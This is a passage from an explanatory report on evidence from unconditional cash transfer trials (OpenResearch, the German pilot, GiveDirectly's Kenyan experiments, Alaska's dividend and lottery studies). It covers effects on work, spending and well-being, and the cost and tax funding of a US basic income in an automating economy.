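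A temporary payment of about $1,000 a month to younger people on low incomes probably reduces the share in work by around 4 percentage points, and hours by around 5%. These reductions are real but limited. They are at the stronger end of economists' earlier estimates. A 2012 review for the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 1% rise in income reduces work by between zero and 0.1%, while employment in the OpenResearch study fell by about 0.19% for each 1% rise in income.

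All 30 American trials took place at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it, when emergency benefits were followed by a rapid recovery in hiring and high inflation. Most of the OpenResearch results come from 2022 and 2023, when jobs were easy to find. The fall in work was considerably larger in Texas than in Illinois, and employment was growing much faster in Texas. One explanation is that people leave a job more readily when they are confident of finding another. If so, the same payment would reduce employment by less in a labour market where automation had made jobs scarce. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Texas also had lower living costs and weaker public benefits, and the researchers hadn't planned to compare the two states.

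## What do recipients spend the money on, and are they better off?

In the OpenResearch study, recipients spent most of the money that didn't replace lost earnings on food, rent, cars and other ordinary costs, and had saved almost nothing extra by the time the payments stopped. They felt less stressed for about a year. German recipients saved much more of their money, and the improvement in their mental health lasted.

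### Food, rent and cars

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, surveyed the study's participants about their spending. Recipients spent $310 a month more than the comparison group, with a confidence interval from $184 to $435. These are the main categories:

| Monthly spending | Comparison group | Increase for recipients | Increase in percent |
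|---|---|---|---|
| Food and non-alcoholic drinks | $967 | $67 | 7% |
| Rent | $602 | $52 | 9% |
| Car payments and insurance | $366 | $30 | 8% |
| Health care | $233 | $20 | 9% |
| Children and childcare | $189 | $22 | 12% |
| Other transport | $189 | $20 | 11% |
| Clothing and personal care | $176 | $15 | 9% |
| Alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and gambling | $138 | $13 | 9% |
| Gifts and loans to family, and charity | $84 | $22 | 26% |
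| All spending | $3,979 | $310 | 8% |

Recipients mostly bought a little more of what they were already buying. Only 7 to 18 cents of each dollar went on food, whereas studies have found that a dollar of food stamps raises food spending by 16 to 60 cents. Spending on housing took longer to change because people had to find somewhere to move to. It rose by about $11 a month in the first year and was $58 a month higher in the third.

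Recipients increased their giving to other people by a larger percentage than any other kind of spending. OpenResearch describes a recipient called Zelda, who had borrowed from her sister-in-law when her electricity was shut off and who lent money to her sister-in-law once the payments began.

In exploratory comparisons, the increase in spending varied with recipients' initial income. Spending rose by $294 a month among those below the poverty line and by $427 among those with one to two times that income. Among those with two to three times the poverty line, it rose by only $71, which is not statistically significant. Earnings fell more in this last group than in the other two.

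### The $400 a month that the surveys missed

The surveys showed that recipients spent $310 more a month, a third of the extra $950 they received. Household earnings fell by about $267 a month, and net worth fell slightly. That leaves about $400 a month, or 42 cents of each dollar, unaccounted for in the data.

Bartik and colleagues think most of it went on spending that people forgot to report. The US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey has the same problem. In 2022 it captured about 73% of the spending that the national accounts record for comparable items, partly because the accounts also use retailers' sales. People report rent accurately but forget irregular purchases. The study's questions resembled the government's, and its comparison group reported almost the same spending as similar people in the government survey, so the study probably missed a similar share. Correcting for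 this raises the measured 33 cents to 44.

The researchers' other reason is that they couldn't find the money elsewhere. The extra payments totaled $34,200 over three years, and the data rule out a rise in net worth of more than about $5,600. After the payments ended, the researchers also asked about large one-off costs such as house deposits, renovations and court fines. Only gifts to other people had risen noticeably, and the surveys had already counted those.

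In the latest version of their paper, Bartik and colleagues estimate that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of each dollar, down from 65 to 81 cents in the first version. The difference is probably due to the larger fall in earnings that Vivalt and colleagues now report, since a dollar that replaces lost wages can't also pay for extra shopping. In the first version, the bottom of the range assumed that recipients had saved $5,000 more than the comparison group. The top was not measured directly, but assumed that all the unexplained money was spending. If recipients cut back on work as much as the payroll records alone suggest, the true figure is lower.

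### Why the Germans saved and the Americans didn't

By the end of the study, American recipients had about $1,000 more in financial assets than the comparison group and about $1,800 more debt, mostly car loans and mortgages. Neither difference is statistically significant. Recipients seem to have built up some savings and then used them, because their net worth was about $1,000 above the comparison group's in the second year and $2,800 below it in the third. Their spending varied less from month to month. But their required debt payments were about $50 a month higher, so some had larger bills just as the $1,000 monthly payments stopped.

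German recipients saved about a third of their €1,200 a month, more than twice as much as the comparison group, and gave nearly 8% to charity, family and friends, according to Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*. Recipients in both trials knew in advance that the payments would last three years, so the time limit can't explain the difference between the trials. But it makes the low saving in both a little surprising, because a 30-year-old who wanted to spread $34,200 evenly over the next 50 years would spend $57 a month and save the rest. A permanent payment would remove that reason to save, so people would probably spend more of it.

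Income is a better explanation. The Germans lived alone on €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax, while the American households averaged three people and about $2,500 a month. When they joined, fewer than 40% of the American participants could have paid an unexpected $400 bill, and people who can't do that usually have more urgent uses for $1,000 than saving it. There is some evidence against this, though. In the American study, the poorer half of households seem to have added more to their financial assets than the better-off half, although the estimates are imprecise.

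### Alcohol and drugs

Recipients spent little of the money on alcohol and drugs, despite the common objection that people will use cash payments this way. Their spending on alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and gambling combined rose by $13 a month, or 1.4 cents of each extra dollar. It grew at about the same rate as the rest of their spending. People may not admit to all of it, but even if they hid three-quarters of the increase, it would only be about 5 cents of each extra dollar.

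*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients drank more often, but were less likely to say that drinking or hangovers interfered with their responsibilities, and used painkillers without a prescription on fewer days. None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The objection that recipients spend the money on alcohol and drugs is wrong about the typical recipient, though a small rise in drinking is plausible.

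### Health and stress in the American study

In the first year, recipients' stress was almost a tenth of a standard deviation lower than the comparison group's, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement had disappeared by the second year, and by the third recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though that difference could be due to chance. Food security also improved at first, but the gain faded.

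Physical health didn't improve. The researchers used questionnaires and blood tests, including tests for diabetes risk and cholesterol, and could rule out an overall gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations. Economists who forecast the results had expected a larger gain. The study provides little evidence about deaths, which are rare among people this young.

Recipients got more medical care. They spent about $20 more a month on it, went to the dentist more often, and had about 23% more hospital stays. The extra care could improve their health later, but hospital stays are expensive. In the most recent version of their paper, Miller and colleagues also report that the health of children in recipients' households didn't change.

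Families otherwise changed little. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found no effect on household stability, although other household members were more likely to be in education or training. They also found some signs of better relationships between partners.

### Lasting gains in Germany

The German trial found that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had better mental health. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (2025), by the same researchers, describes the gains as large and robust and reports that recipients also felt more in control of their lives, slept better and spent more time with friends. Bohmann and colleagues report that the effects persisted.

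The gains lasted in Germany but not in the United States, and the American result doesn't look like a fluke. *Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan et al., 2025), a study of the Compton pilot, reports that in several American trials, payments had no effect on hardship and health, or even made them worse.

Miller and colleagues suggest that American recipients worried they might not be able to keep up their rent and debt payments. The Germans had savings to fall back on. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because the improvement in stress was gone by the second year, when recipients still had a year of cash payments to come and slightly higher net worth than the comparison group.

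Another possibility is that the money was enough for the Germans but not for the Americans. *How effective is more money?* reports on an American trial that gave people a single payment of $500 or $2,000, or nothing. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues concluded that getting some money but not enough drew people's attention to the needs they still couldn't meet, which distressed them. That seems more likely to happen to a family of three with overdue bills than to a single person with a steady job. But if this were the whole explanation, the better-off Americans should have gained more than the poorest. The only group in the OpenResearch study whose physical and mental health seemed to improve was people who had been skipping medical care because of the cost, and even that result could be chance.

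The German researchers think cash improves well-being when it gives people the power to make meaningful changes. They base this on recipients reporting more autonomy. However, recipients rated both their own autonomy and their own happiness, and happy people may feel more in control.

The design of the German trial may also have inflated its results. Everyone in the comparison group had applied for a basic income and not received one, which could have made them unhappy. The Americans didn't know beforehand that anyone would get $1,000. But disappointment should fade over three years, and the German gains didn't fade. A trial with 107 recipients also tends to overstate the effects it detects, since small estimates don't reach statistical significance. The true German effect is probably positive but smaller than the estimate. The difference in starting incomes seems the most likely reason the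 two trials had different results, but they differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Young children

In Baby's First Years, an American trial, low-income mothers in four metropolitan areas received either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after they gave birth in 2018 or 2019. In the first three years, mothers who received the higher amount spent more money on things for their children and more time on early learning activities (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth on family investments*).

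At age four, children whose mothers received $333 had no better language, social and emotional skills, or executive function (the ability to plan and control impulses) than the others, according to AEI's *Free cash to poor families isn't helping the kids*. The latest results, from Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2026), also report no impact on brain activity at that age, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. The team plans to test the children again at six and eight, according to Baby's First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026).

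CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty advocacy group, argues that $333 may be too little to matter, especially because it didn't rise with inflation or the number of children in the family. This is a reasonable point, since prices rose by roughly a quarter over the period. The OpenResearch payments were three times as large and didn't improve children's health either, but they didn't start at birth, and health is a different outcome from language or self-control. Government emergency payments during the pandemic may also have made differences between the groups harder to detect, since families in both received them.

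The evidence counts against one explanation, that the money never reached the children. Their mothers spent more money and time on them, but this had no detectable effect on their test results at age four. Effects could still appear at school age, but nobody has shown that yet.

### How much of an extra dollar people spend within a year

Economists call the part of an extra dollar that a person spends the marginal propensity to consume. Most estimates cover only a few weeks after a one-off payment:

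- Americans who received $1,200 from the government in April 2020 spent 46% of it within two weeks, and those living from paycheck to paycheck spent 60%, according to *Heterogeneity in the Marginal Propensity to Consume* (2020).
- Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues, in *Income Liquidity and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments*, put the share at 25% to 40% in the first weeks, with more spending by people who had low incomes or little cash.
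- In a randomised experiment, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five Facts about MPCs*, found that people spent 23% of a cash-like payment within a month. When the money was on a card that expired after three weeks, they spent 61%.

Estimates of the share of a payment that people spend vary a lot and are hard to apply to a monthly income. Sokolova (2022), in *Marginal Propensity to Consume in Recessions*, combined many such estimates and found that people spend a smaller share when the payment is larger or when they already have plenty of savings. The share rises by 4 to 5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of unemployment. If automation caused mass unemployment, people might therefore spend a larger share of a basic income than they did in the trials.

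Nobody has published an estimate of how much of a monthly payment low-income people spend within a year. The closest estimate is for Norwegian lottery winners, who spent about 58% of their winnings in the first year and about 85% by the third, according to a study that Bartik and colleagues cite. Those winners weren't especially poor, and they received the money all at once. In the OpenResearch study, measured spending in the first year was around a tenth below the three-year average. Applying that difference to the range of 56 to 74 cents gives roughly 50 to 70 cents for the first year.

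Low-income recipients probably spend about 60 cents of each extra dollar within a year, mainly because they work less. Households in the OpenResearch study were only about 72 cents better off for each dollar they received, so 60 cents is more than four-fifths of their gain. Higher-income people would probably spend less of each dollar.

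## What do short trials leave out?

Most cash trials in rich countries paid scattered individuals for two or three years, used money that didn't come from the recipients' own taxes, and ran while employers were hiring. A national basic income in response to automation would differ in all these ways. A permanent payment, and the taxes to fund it, would probably reduce work more than the trials suggest. The other two differences work in the opposite direction. If a whole community receives the money, its spending creates jobs, and if jobs are scarce, someone else can take the job a recipient leaves.

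### Payments for life

In theory, a permanent payment should reduce work by more than a three-year one because it makes people much richer. At $1,000 a month, three years of payments add up to $36,000 and fifty years to $600,000. Leaving a job is also riskier when the money will soon stop. Short trials can also have the opposite bias and overstate the reduction in work. In the negative income tax experiments, payments shrank as earnings rose, so people had a reason to take time off before the payments ended. This mostly doesn't apply to recent trials, because their payments didn't shrink with earnings.

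Lottery winners provide the cleanest evidence, since chance decides who wins and the winners keep the money. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016, and compared them with people who won later. The winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%, soon after the win and stayed lower.

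The researchers then converted each prize into the yearly income it would provide for the rest of the winner's life. The average was about $8,000 a year after tax, which is within the range of American basic income proposals. For each extra dollar of yearly income, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, and spent 60 cents more. In the OpenResearch study, household income fell by only about 28 cents per dollar.

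Part of that difference is probably due to who received the money. For every $100 of winnings, the poorest quarter of households earned $1.30 a year less and the richest quarter $3.10 less, against an average of $2.30. If the 50-cent drop per dollar varies with income in the same proportion, the poorest quarter would earn about 28 cents less per dollar, the same as in the OpenResearch study. This rough calculation suggests that the trials may not be far wrong about people on low incomes. Middle and high earners, whom the trials mostly excluded, seem to reduce their earnings much more.

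Earlier American lottery studies reported smaller effects, but Golosov and colleagues argue that those studies measured earnings and prizes in ways that hid much of the response, so forecasts based on them are probably too low. European estimates are lower even with comparable measures. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues estimate in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish winners earn 17 cents less per dollar of unearned income at age 20 and 4 cents less at age 60. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work considerably more in the United States than in Sweden.

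### Alaska, Iran and the Cherokee

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The money comes from a state fund built from oil revenue. The dividend has generally been above $1,000 since 1996 and reached $2,072 in 2015. The average family receives about $3,900 a year, which is worth about $119,000 over a lifetime.

Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no comparison group within the state. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that together resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some of these people may have given up full-time jobs, and others may have started working because they could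 do so part-time. The data don't show which was more common. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

In a 2018 study that Jones and Marinescu discuss, Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskan families of different sizes in years with larger and smaller dividends, and found that the dividend does make Alaskans work less. Both results can be right, because comparing Alaskan families with each other shows how people respond to having more money, while comparing Alaska with other states also captures the effect of a whole state spending its dividend.

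Jones and Marinescu estimate both parts. Judging by the Swedish lottery results, the extra income alone should lower the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. The extra spending should raise it by 1.0 point, because shops and restaurants need more staff. The net effect is a fall of 0.7 points, which a study of one state could easily miss. They also found signs that people worked less in industries that sell mainly outside Alaska, but almost no change in industries that sell to Alaskans. This fits the idea that local spending supports employment, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

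The dividend is small next to a full basic income of $12,000, and in 2015 it was $2,072, about a sixth as much. Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. In December 2010 the government raised the prices of bread and energy to between two and nine times their previous level and gave people monthly cash to compensate. About 70 million people received the cash in 2011, according to IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, an article by the two economists who studied the programme. The payments came to 29% of the median household's income.

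In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared households that registered on time with the roughly 30% that registered late and missed the first three months of payments. Work changed no differently in the two groups, but this is a weak test, because three months is a short time and the late households may have known that money was coming. Their second comparison, between households that gained more and less relative to their income, is better. After subtracting higher energy bills, the payments were worth 3.2% of income for the richest fifth of households and 44.3% for the poorest fifth. The households that gained most didn't work less, and women and the self-employed worked more. The one exception they found was young people with weak ties to the labour market.

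This is encouraging, but higher prices cancelled part of the payment, so its income effect was smaller than expected from the 29% figure. The United States also tightened sanctions in 2012, which reduced demand for workers in Iran and made data from later years hard to interpret.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, shares casino profits with its members without conditions. Akee and colleagues found in 2010 that the payments did not affect how much people worked. However, the casino also created jobs, which may have hidden a small reduction in work. The payments reached a small share of the area's population, so local spending is unlikely to explain the result.

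The Cherokee payments also had effects that a three-year trial can't measure. Children in families that received the payments completed more schooling and had fewer drug problems and criminal convictions, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). GiveDirectly is a charity that gives cash to poor households, so it has an interest in such findings, but they come from independent researchers. Effects like these take a decade or more to appear, so Baby's First Years could not have found them by the time the children were four.

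Short trials probably understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work. The lottery evidence deserves the most weight in judging a full basic income, because Alaska's payments were too small to live on and higher prices offset part of Iran's.

### Kenyan villages where every adult received money

GiveDirectly is also running the largest experiment with universal payments, in 295 villages in rural Kenya. Each adult in 44 of the villages receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years, which is enough for basic food. In another 80 villages, adults received the same amount for two years. In 71, they received about $500 almost at once, worth as much as the two years of payments. The other 100 villages received nothing.

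Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020. By then all three groups had received about the same amount, but only the 12-year group expected another ten years of payments. The first column of the table gives the average in the villages that received nothing, and the other columns give differences from that average. The self-employment figures combine farms and other businesses, and the dollar amounts adjust for Kenyan prices.

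| Outcome | Villages without payments | 12-year payments | Two-year payments | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of wage work per household per year | 1,032 | −100 | −69 | −27 |
| Hours of self-employment per household per year | 1,720 | +162 | +179 | +107 |
| Total hours | 2,752 | +62 | +110 | +79 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | $2,518 | +$503 | +$672 | +$1,275 |
| Farms and other businesses per village | 73 | +10 | +3 | +15 |

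Total hours rose slightly in all three groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. For the 12-year payments, the data rule out a fall of more than about 3%. People did less wage work, mostly on other people's farms, and spent more time on their own farms and shops. The combined profits of businesses in the 12-year villages, before counting the family's own labour, were about 50% higher than in the villages without payments.

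The 12-year and two-year groups differed only in what they expected to receive later, so comparing them directly tests the effect of permanence. Their working hours were not significantly different, so in these villages, at least, the promise of another decade of money didn't make people stop working.

Lump sums did at least as well as the 12-year income on most economic measures, which surprised many people because the 12-year income is worth more in total, about $3,300 per adult. In OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who wasn't involved, called the finding impressive. Lump sums probably did well because a shop needs a lot of stock before it can earn anything, and people who can't easily borrow or save struggle to build up that money from small monthly payments. People in the 12-year villages got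 around this by joining savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. They paid about 70% more into these clubs than people in villages without payments.

Lump sums reduced depression only about half as much as the 12-year payments did. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because lump-sum recipients had already made their investments and had no more money coming if their businesses failed.

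Many of these results wouldn't carry over to a rich country. Before the experiment, 85% of the Kenyan households had gone hungry in the previous year, and most farmed their own land. A few hundred dollars can start a business in such a village. Americans who received $1,000 a month showed no statistically significant increase in starting businesses, and most people in rich countries need an employer.

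### How spending reaches the neighbours

In an earlier Kenyan experiment, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied 653 villages and randomly varied how many in each area received money, to measure effects on people who got nothing. In the year when payments peaked, they were worth more than 15% of the recipient villages' output.

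Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than similar households in areas that received less money. They earned the extra money mostly through higher wages from businesses that had more customers. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and recipients didn't meaningfully change how much they worked in total.

The researchers estimate a local multiplier of 2.5, meaning each dollar from outside raised local income by about $2.50. Households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services that local people produced. A shopkeeper who received that 76 cents spent about 58 cents of it locally, the next person about 44 cents, and so on. If this continued forever, the total would be 0.76 / (1 − 0.76), or about $3.20, somewhat above the researchers' estimate. The effects also seem to last. In June 2026, GiveDirectly reported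 early follow-up results in which recipients were still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. Ten-year results are due by June 2027.

Output could rise this much without pushing up prices because many local businesses had spare time. The average shop or workshop had only 1.9 customers an hour. The owner of a grain mill can serve more people without buying another mill or hiring anyone. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, surveyed Kenyan firms and found most idle capacity in small firms and remote places. Their model gives a multiplier of 1.5, which is lower than the experiment's estimate but within its margin of error. The model predicts smaller multipliers in cities and for larger payments, because firms that are already busy raise their prices instead of selling more.

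The multiplier in a rich country would probably be lower still, because firms there use more of their capacity. Capacity use in the United States, for example, is more than 20% higher than in Nigeria. A wealthy town also buys more of its goods from elsewhere, so less of the money stays in town. The Alaskan estimate, that the extra spending raised employment by 1.0 point, is a better guide for American policy than the Kenyan figure.

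In rich countries too, a trial that pays a few people in each town misses the jobs that recipients' spending would create if everyone were paid. It therefore overstates the fall in total work, even when it measures the recipients' own response correctly. Walker and colleagues calculate that a simple comparison of paid and unpaid villages would miss about 40% of the income gains in the Kenyan case, because the unpaid villages gained too.

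Community-wide payments could also change attitudes to work. Miguel (2025), in a lecture on these experiments, counts social norms and politics among the effects that reach beyond markets. Such effects may explain part of the fall in participation in Dauphin. Scattered trials would miss them and so understate how much less people would work. The Kenyan villages showed no sign of this, but few people in a poor farming village can afford to stop working, whatever their neighbours do. The evidence for the spending effect is stronger, so on balance the trials probably overstate the fall in work, by a modest amount in a rich country.

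### Somebody has to pay the tax

None of this evidence includes the taxes that would fund a national basic income. Donors paid for both Kenyan experiments, a casino paid the Cherokee, and an investment fund pays Alaskans. Iran raised the money through higher energy prices, which don't directly reduce what people earn from an extra hour of work. Kim and Van Vuren point out that large cash programmes are a significant burden on government budgets in poor countries, while the trials that found positive multipliers and little inflation did not impose that burden on the people they studied. If the people of a Kenyan county had paid for their own transfers, taxpayers would have had less to spend in local shops.

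For an average earner, a trial and a tax-funded basic income have almost opposite effects. Suppose average earnings are $60,000, people pay 25% tax on each extra dollar, and the government raises that rate by 20 percentage points to pay everyone $12,000. The average earner pays $12,000 more in tax and receives $12,000, so there is no income effect. But they keep only $55 of an extra $100 of pay, down from $75, a cut of 27%.

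How much less the average earner would work depends on how strongly people respond to changes in take-home pay, which economists disagree about. If a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by 1%, the average earner works about 3% less. If the same cut reduces work by 3%, the average earner works 8% less. The OpenResearch result, 16 cents of lost income per dollar, implies that $12,000 would reduce this person's earnings by about 3%. That is at the low end of the range, and it relies on an income effect that wouldn't exist.

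As in the earlier worked example, the scheme would make high earners poorer, which gives them a reason to work more. This effect could be large, because rich lottery winners cut their earnings most when they gained money. If people respond to losing money as they do to gaining it, moving $100 of wealth from the richest quarter of households to the poorest would raise the richest quarter's yearly earnings by $3.10 and lower the poorest quarter's by $1.30, so the income effects alone would increase total earnings. But nobody has tested whether people respond to losses and gains in the same way, and the higher tax rate discourages everyone from earning an extra dollar.

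The lost earnings also reduce tax revenue. Lottery winners paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings for each dollar of extra income, so a government would have to raise about $1.10 to give away $1, and more if its new taxes reduced work further.

Short cash trials probably understate how much less people would work under a basic income funded by taxes on wages, because the trials don't include those taxes. The closest experimental evidence comes from the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s, which reduced payments as recipients earned more. This acted like a tax on recipients, but everyone else's taxes stayed the same. Economists have to rely on models to estimate the effect on a whole country. A basic income funded by oil, land or the profits of AI companies would avoid most of this problem, as long as the tax didn't reduce investment enough to lower wages. In that case, Alaska's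 oil-funded dividend would be a better guide than any trial.

### What happens when there aren't enough jobs

The trials also measure recipients' work in places where employers are looking for staff. In the years covered by most of the OpenResearch results, when someone quit a warehouse job, the employer usually had trouble filling it. In an economy that had lost many jobs to machines, other people would be waiting to take that job.

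Economists call it job rationing when more people want work at the going wage than employers will hire, and pay doesn't fall enough to close the gap. Suppose a town has 100 people who want to work and only 90 jobs. Ten people will be unemployed, however hard they search. If a basic income leads four workers to quit, four of the unemployed take their jobs, so employment stays at 90 and the town produces as much as before. Both groups presumably prefer the change, since those who quit have more free time and their replacements have wages.

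Employment in this town equals the number of jobs available or the number of people who want them, whichever is smaller. The table compares this town with one that has a job for everyone.

| People who no longer want a job | People who still want one | Employed, if there are 100 jobs | Employed, if there are 90 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | 96 | 96 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
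| 15 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

When there are enough jobs for everyone, each person who leaves the workforce reduces output by one job's worth. If there are only 90 jobs for 100 workers, the first ten people can leave without reducing output, and if 15 leave, output falls by five jobs' worth instead of 15.

A trial in the second town would overstate how much a basic income reduces employment. Suppose researchers pay 50 of the 100 people and compare them with the other 50, and that 45 in each group have jobs at the start. Two recipients quit, and two unemployed people from the comparison group take their jobs. Employment is now 43 out of 50 among recipients and 47 out of 50 in the comparison group, so the researchers report a fall of 8 percentage points. Employment among recipients actually fell by 4 points, and total employment didn't change. Real trials are tiny compared with the labour market around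 them, so few of the vacated jobs go to the comparison group. These trials can measure the recipients' response correctly, but they don't count the people who replace them.

Something similar happened in Kenya, where households in the 12-year villages did 100 fewer hours of wage work a year. The amount of wage work employers paid for didn't fall, and Banerjee and colleagues infer that workers from outside the villages filled the gap. Wages rose, so the gap wasn't filled only by people who had been queuing for jobs at the old wage. The experiment wasn't designed to measure what happened in the villages those workers came from, and a commenter on *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* asked the researchers to track it in future.

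Job rationing also affects which kind of support is best. Jones and Marinescu cite a model by Kroft and colleagues in which taxes reduce employment less across the whole market than for each individual. The best policy in that case looks more like a negative income tax than the earned income tax credit, which pays only people who work. If there are only 90 jobs, a credit that persuades more people to look for work mainly increases competition for those jobs.

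The argument fails if the number of jobs isn't fixed. Over several years, employers create more jobs when workers are easy to find, because vacancies fill quickly and pay rises slowly. If ten people stop looking for work, firms may have to offer higher pay to attract staff, and some will buy a machine or cancel an expansion instead. Over a decade or two, the number of jobs in most economies has roughly followed the number of people who want them. Rationing therefore describes a recession or a sudden wave of layoffs reasonably well, but it is doubtful that it describes normal times.

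It also fails if the unemployed can't do the jobs that others leave. If four nurses quit and the people looking for work used to run call centres, the hospital stays short of nurses. If only two of the four jobs are filled, employment falls from 90 to 88. Automation could make this problem worse by eliminating some occupations while leaving shortages in others.

In the United States, the logic applies only weakly at present, because unemployment is low and some people are always between jobs. It may apply better to young graduates, since firms that use AI have been employing fewer beginners. If one graduate uses a basic income to study for another year, a starter job may go to another who would otherwise have had no offer.

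If automation lowers pay instead of eliminating jobs, everyone who wants work can find it, so nobody is waiting to replace a person who quits, and the town loses output. But employers pay roughly what an extra hour of work is worth to them, so if wages have collapsed, each lost hour reduces the town's output very little. Whether automation cuts jobs or pay, the more it reduces demand for labour, the less it matters that a basic income leads some people to work less. The trials took place in an economy that still needed most of its workers, so they overstate the output that would be lost if people worked less in an economy that no longer did.

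## What would it cost, and who would pay?

Paying $1,000 a month to all 342 million people in the United States would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of the country's output. The net transfer between people would be closer to $1.5 trillion, because most people would return part or all of their payment in tax. Either sum would be hard to raise by taxing wages if automation were shrinking them.

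### Gross cost

Bourne's figure of $3.7 trillion is a little low. At $12,000 a year each, it covers about 308 million people, the US population at the 2010 census. Bourne may have used an old count or left out some residents, such as non-citizens. Including everyone raises the cost from 50% of the federal budget to about 55%. Paying only the roughly 267 million adults, as Andrew Yang proposed, would cost $3.2 trillion.

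### Net cost

Suppose a country has five people, and the government pays each of them $12,000, funded by a flat tax on income. Their average income is $60,000, so the tax rate has to be 20%.

| Income | Payment | Extra tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $25,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
| $45,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| $70,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | −$2,000 |
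| $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but three people gain $22,000 between them and the other two lose $22,000. The net cost is therefore $22,000, or 37% of the gross cost. People pay the rest in tax and get it back as basic income. If American incomes were distributed the same way, a gross cost of $4.1 trillion would mean a net cost of $1.5 trillion.

If a flat tax funds the basic income, the ratio of net to gross cost equals the Hoover index, the share of all income that would have to change hands to make everyone's income equal. If everyone earned the same, the index would be zero, and the government could send out $4.1 trillion a year without making anyone richer or poorer.

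The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. In the United States, the rate would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. The increase would be about 27 points if the government taxed only the income that people now report on their tax returns, which is about $45,000 per resident.

Automation could also make the net cost much larger. Suppose machines shift income towards the top without changing the total, so that the five people earn $0, $0, $10,000, $40,000 and $250,000. The payment and the 20% tax stay the same, but the net cost rises from 37% to 63% of the gross cost, and the richest person pays all of it. The net cost is therefore closer to the gross cost in the kind of economy that the basic income is meant to address. The scheme also depends much more on that one taxpayer staying in the country.

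Paying children the full amount would move money from people without children to families. At a 20% tax rate, a single adult breaks even at an income of $60,000, while a couple with two children receives $48,000 and breaks even at $240,000.

### What replacing existing benefits would save

Ending the main benefits for people with low incomes or no job would cover only about 6% of the gross cost. The federal government spends roughly $100 billion a year on food stamps, $65 billion on Supplemental Security Income (SSI) for poor people who are elderly or disabled, $65 billion on the earned income tax credit and $35 billion on unemployment insurance.

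Social Security, the public pension, is far larger at about $1.6 trillion. But the average retired worker receives around $2,000 a month, so replacing the pension with a basic income of $1,000 a month would halve that worker's benefit. The government could instead deduct $1,000 a month from each pension and pay it back as basic income. This would save up to about $800 billion and leave pensioners' total benefits unchanged, but they would pay taxes to fund the scheme. Even if it also abolished the other benefits, the government would still need about $3 trillion.

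Some poor people would be worse off if a basic income of $1,000 a month replaced their current benefits. SSI pays up to $994 a month in 2026, so a disabled person who receives the maximum would gain $6 a month and lose any food stamps. A single mother of two who earns $18,000 a year can receive about $7,000 from the earned income tax credit and often $6,000 or more in food stamps. If the basic income paid only adults and replaced both, she would get $12,000 a year, at least $1,000 less than she gets now, before paying any new tax. She would gain a lot if her children also received payments. Health insurance is harder to replace, because a fixed sum can't cover the bills of someone who is seriously ill.

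A basic income that replaces benefits for the poor could leave some of the people it is meant to help worse off, while one added to those benefits costs almost the full amount.

### Taxes on wages shrink when they are needed most

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes raise 36% of federal tax revenue and the income tax raises 49%. Only about a fifth of income tax comes from business and investment income.

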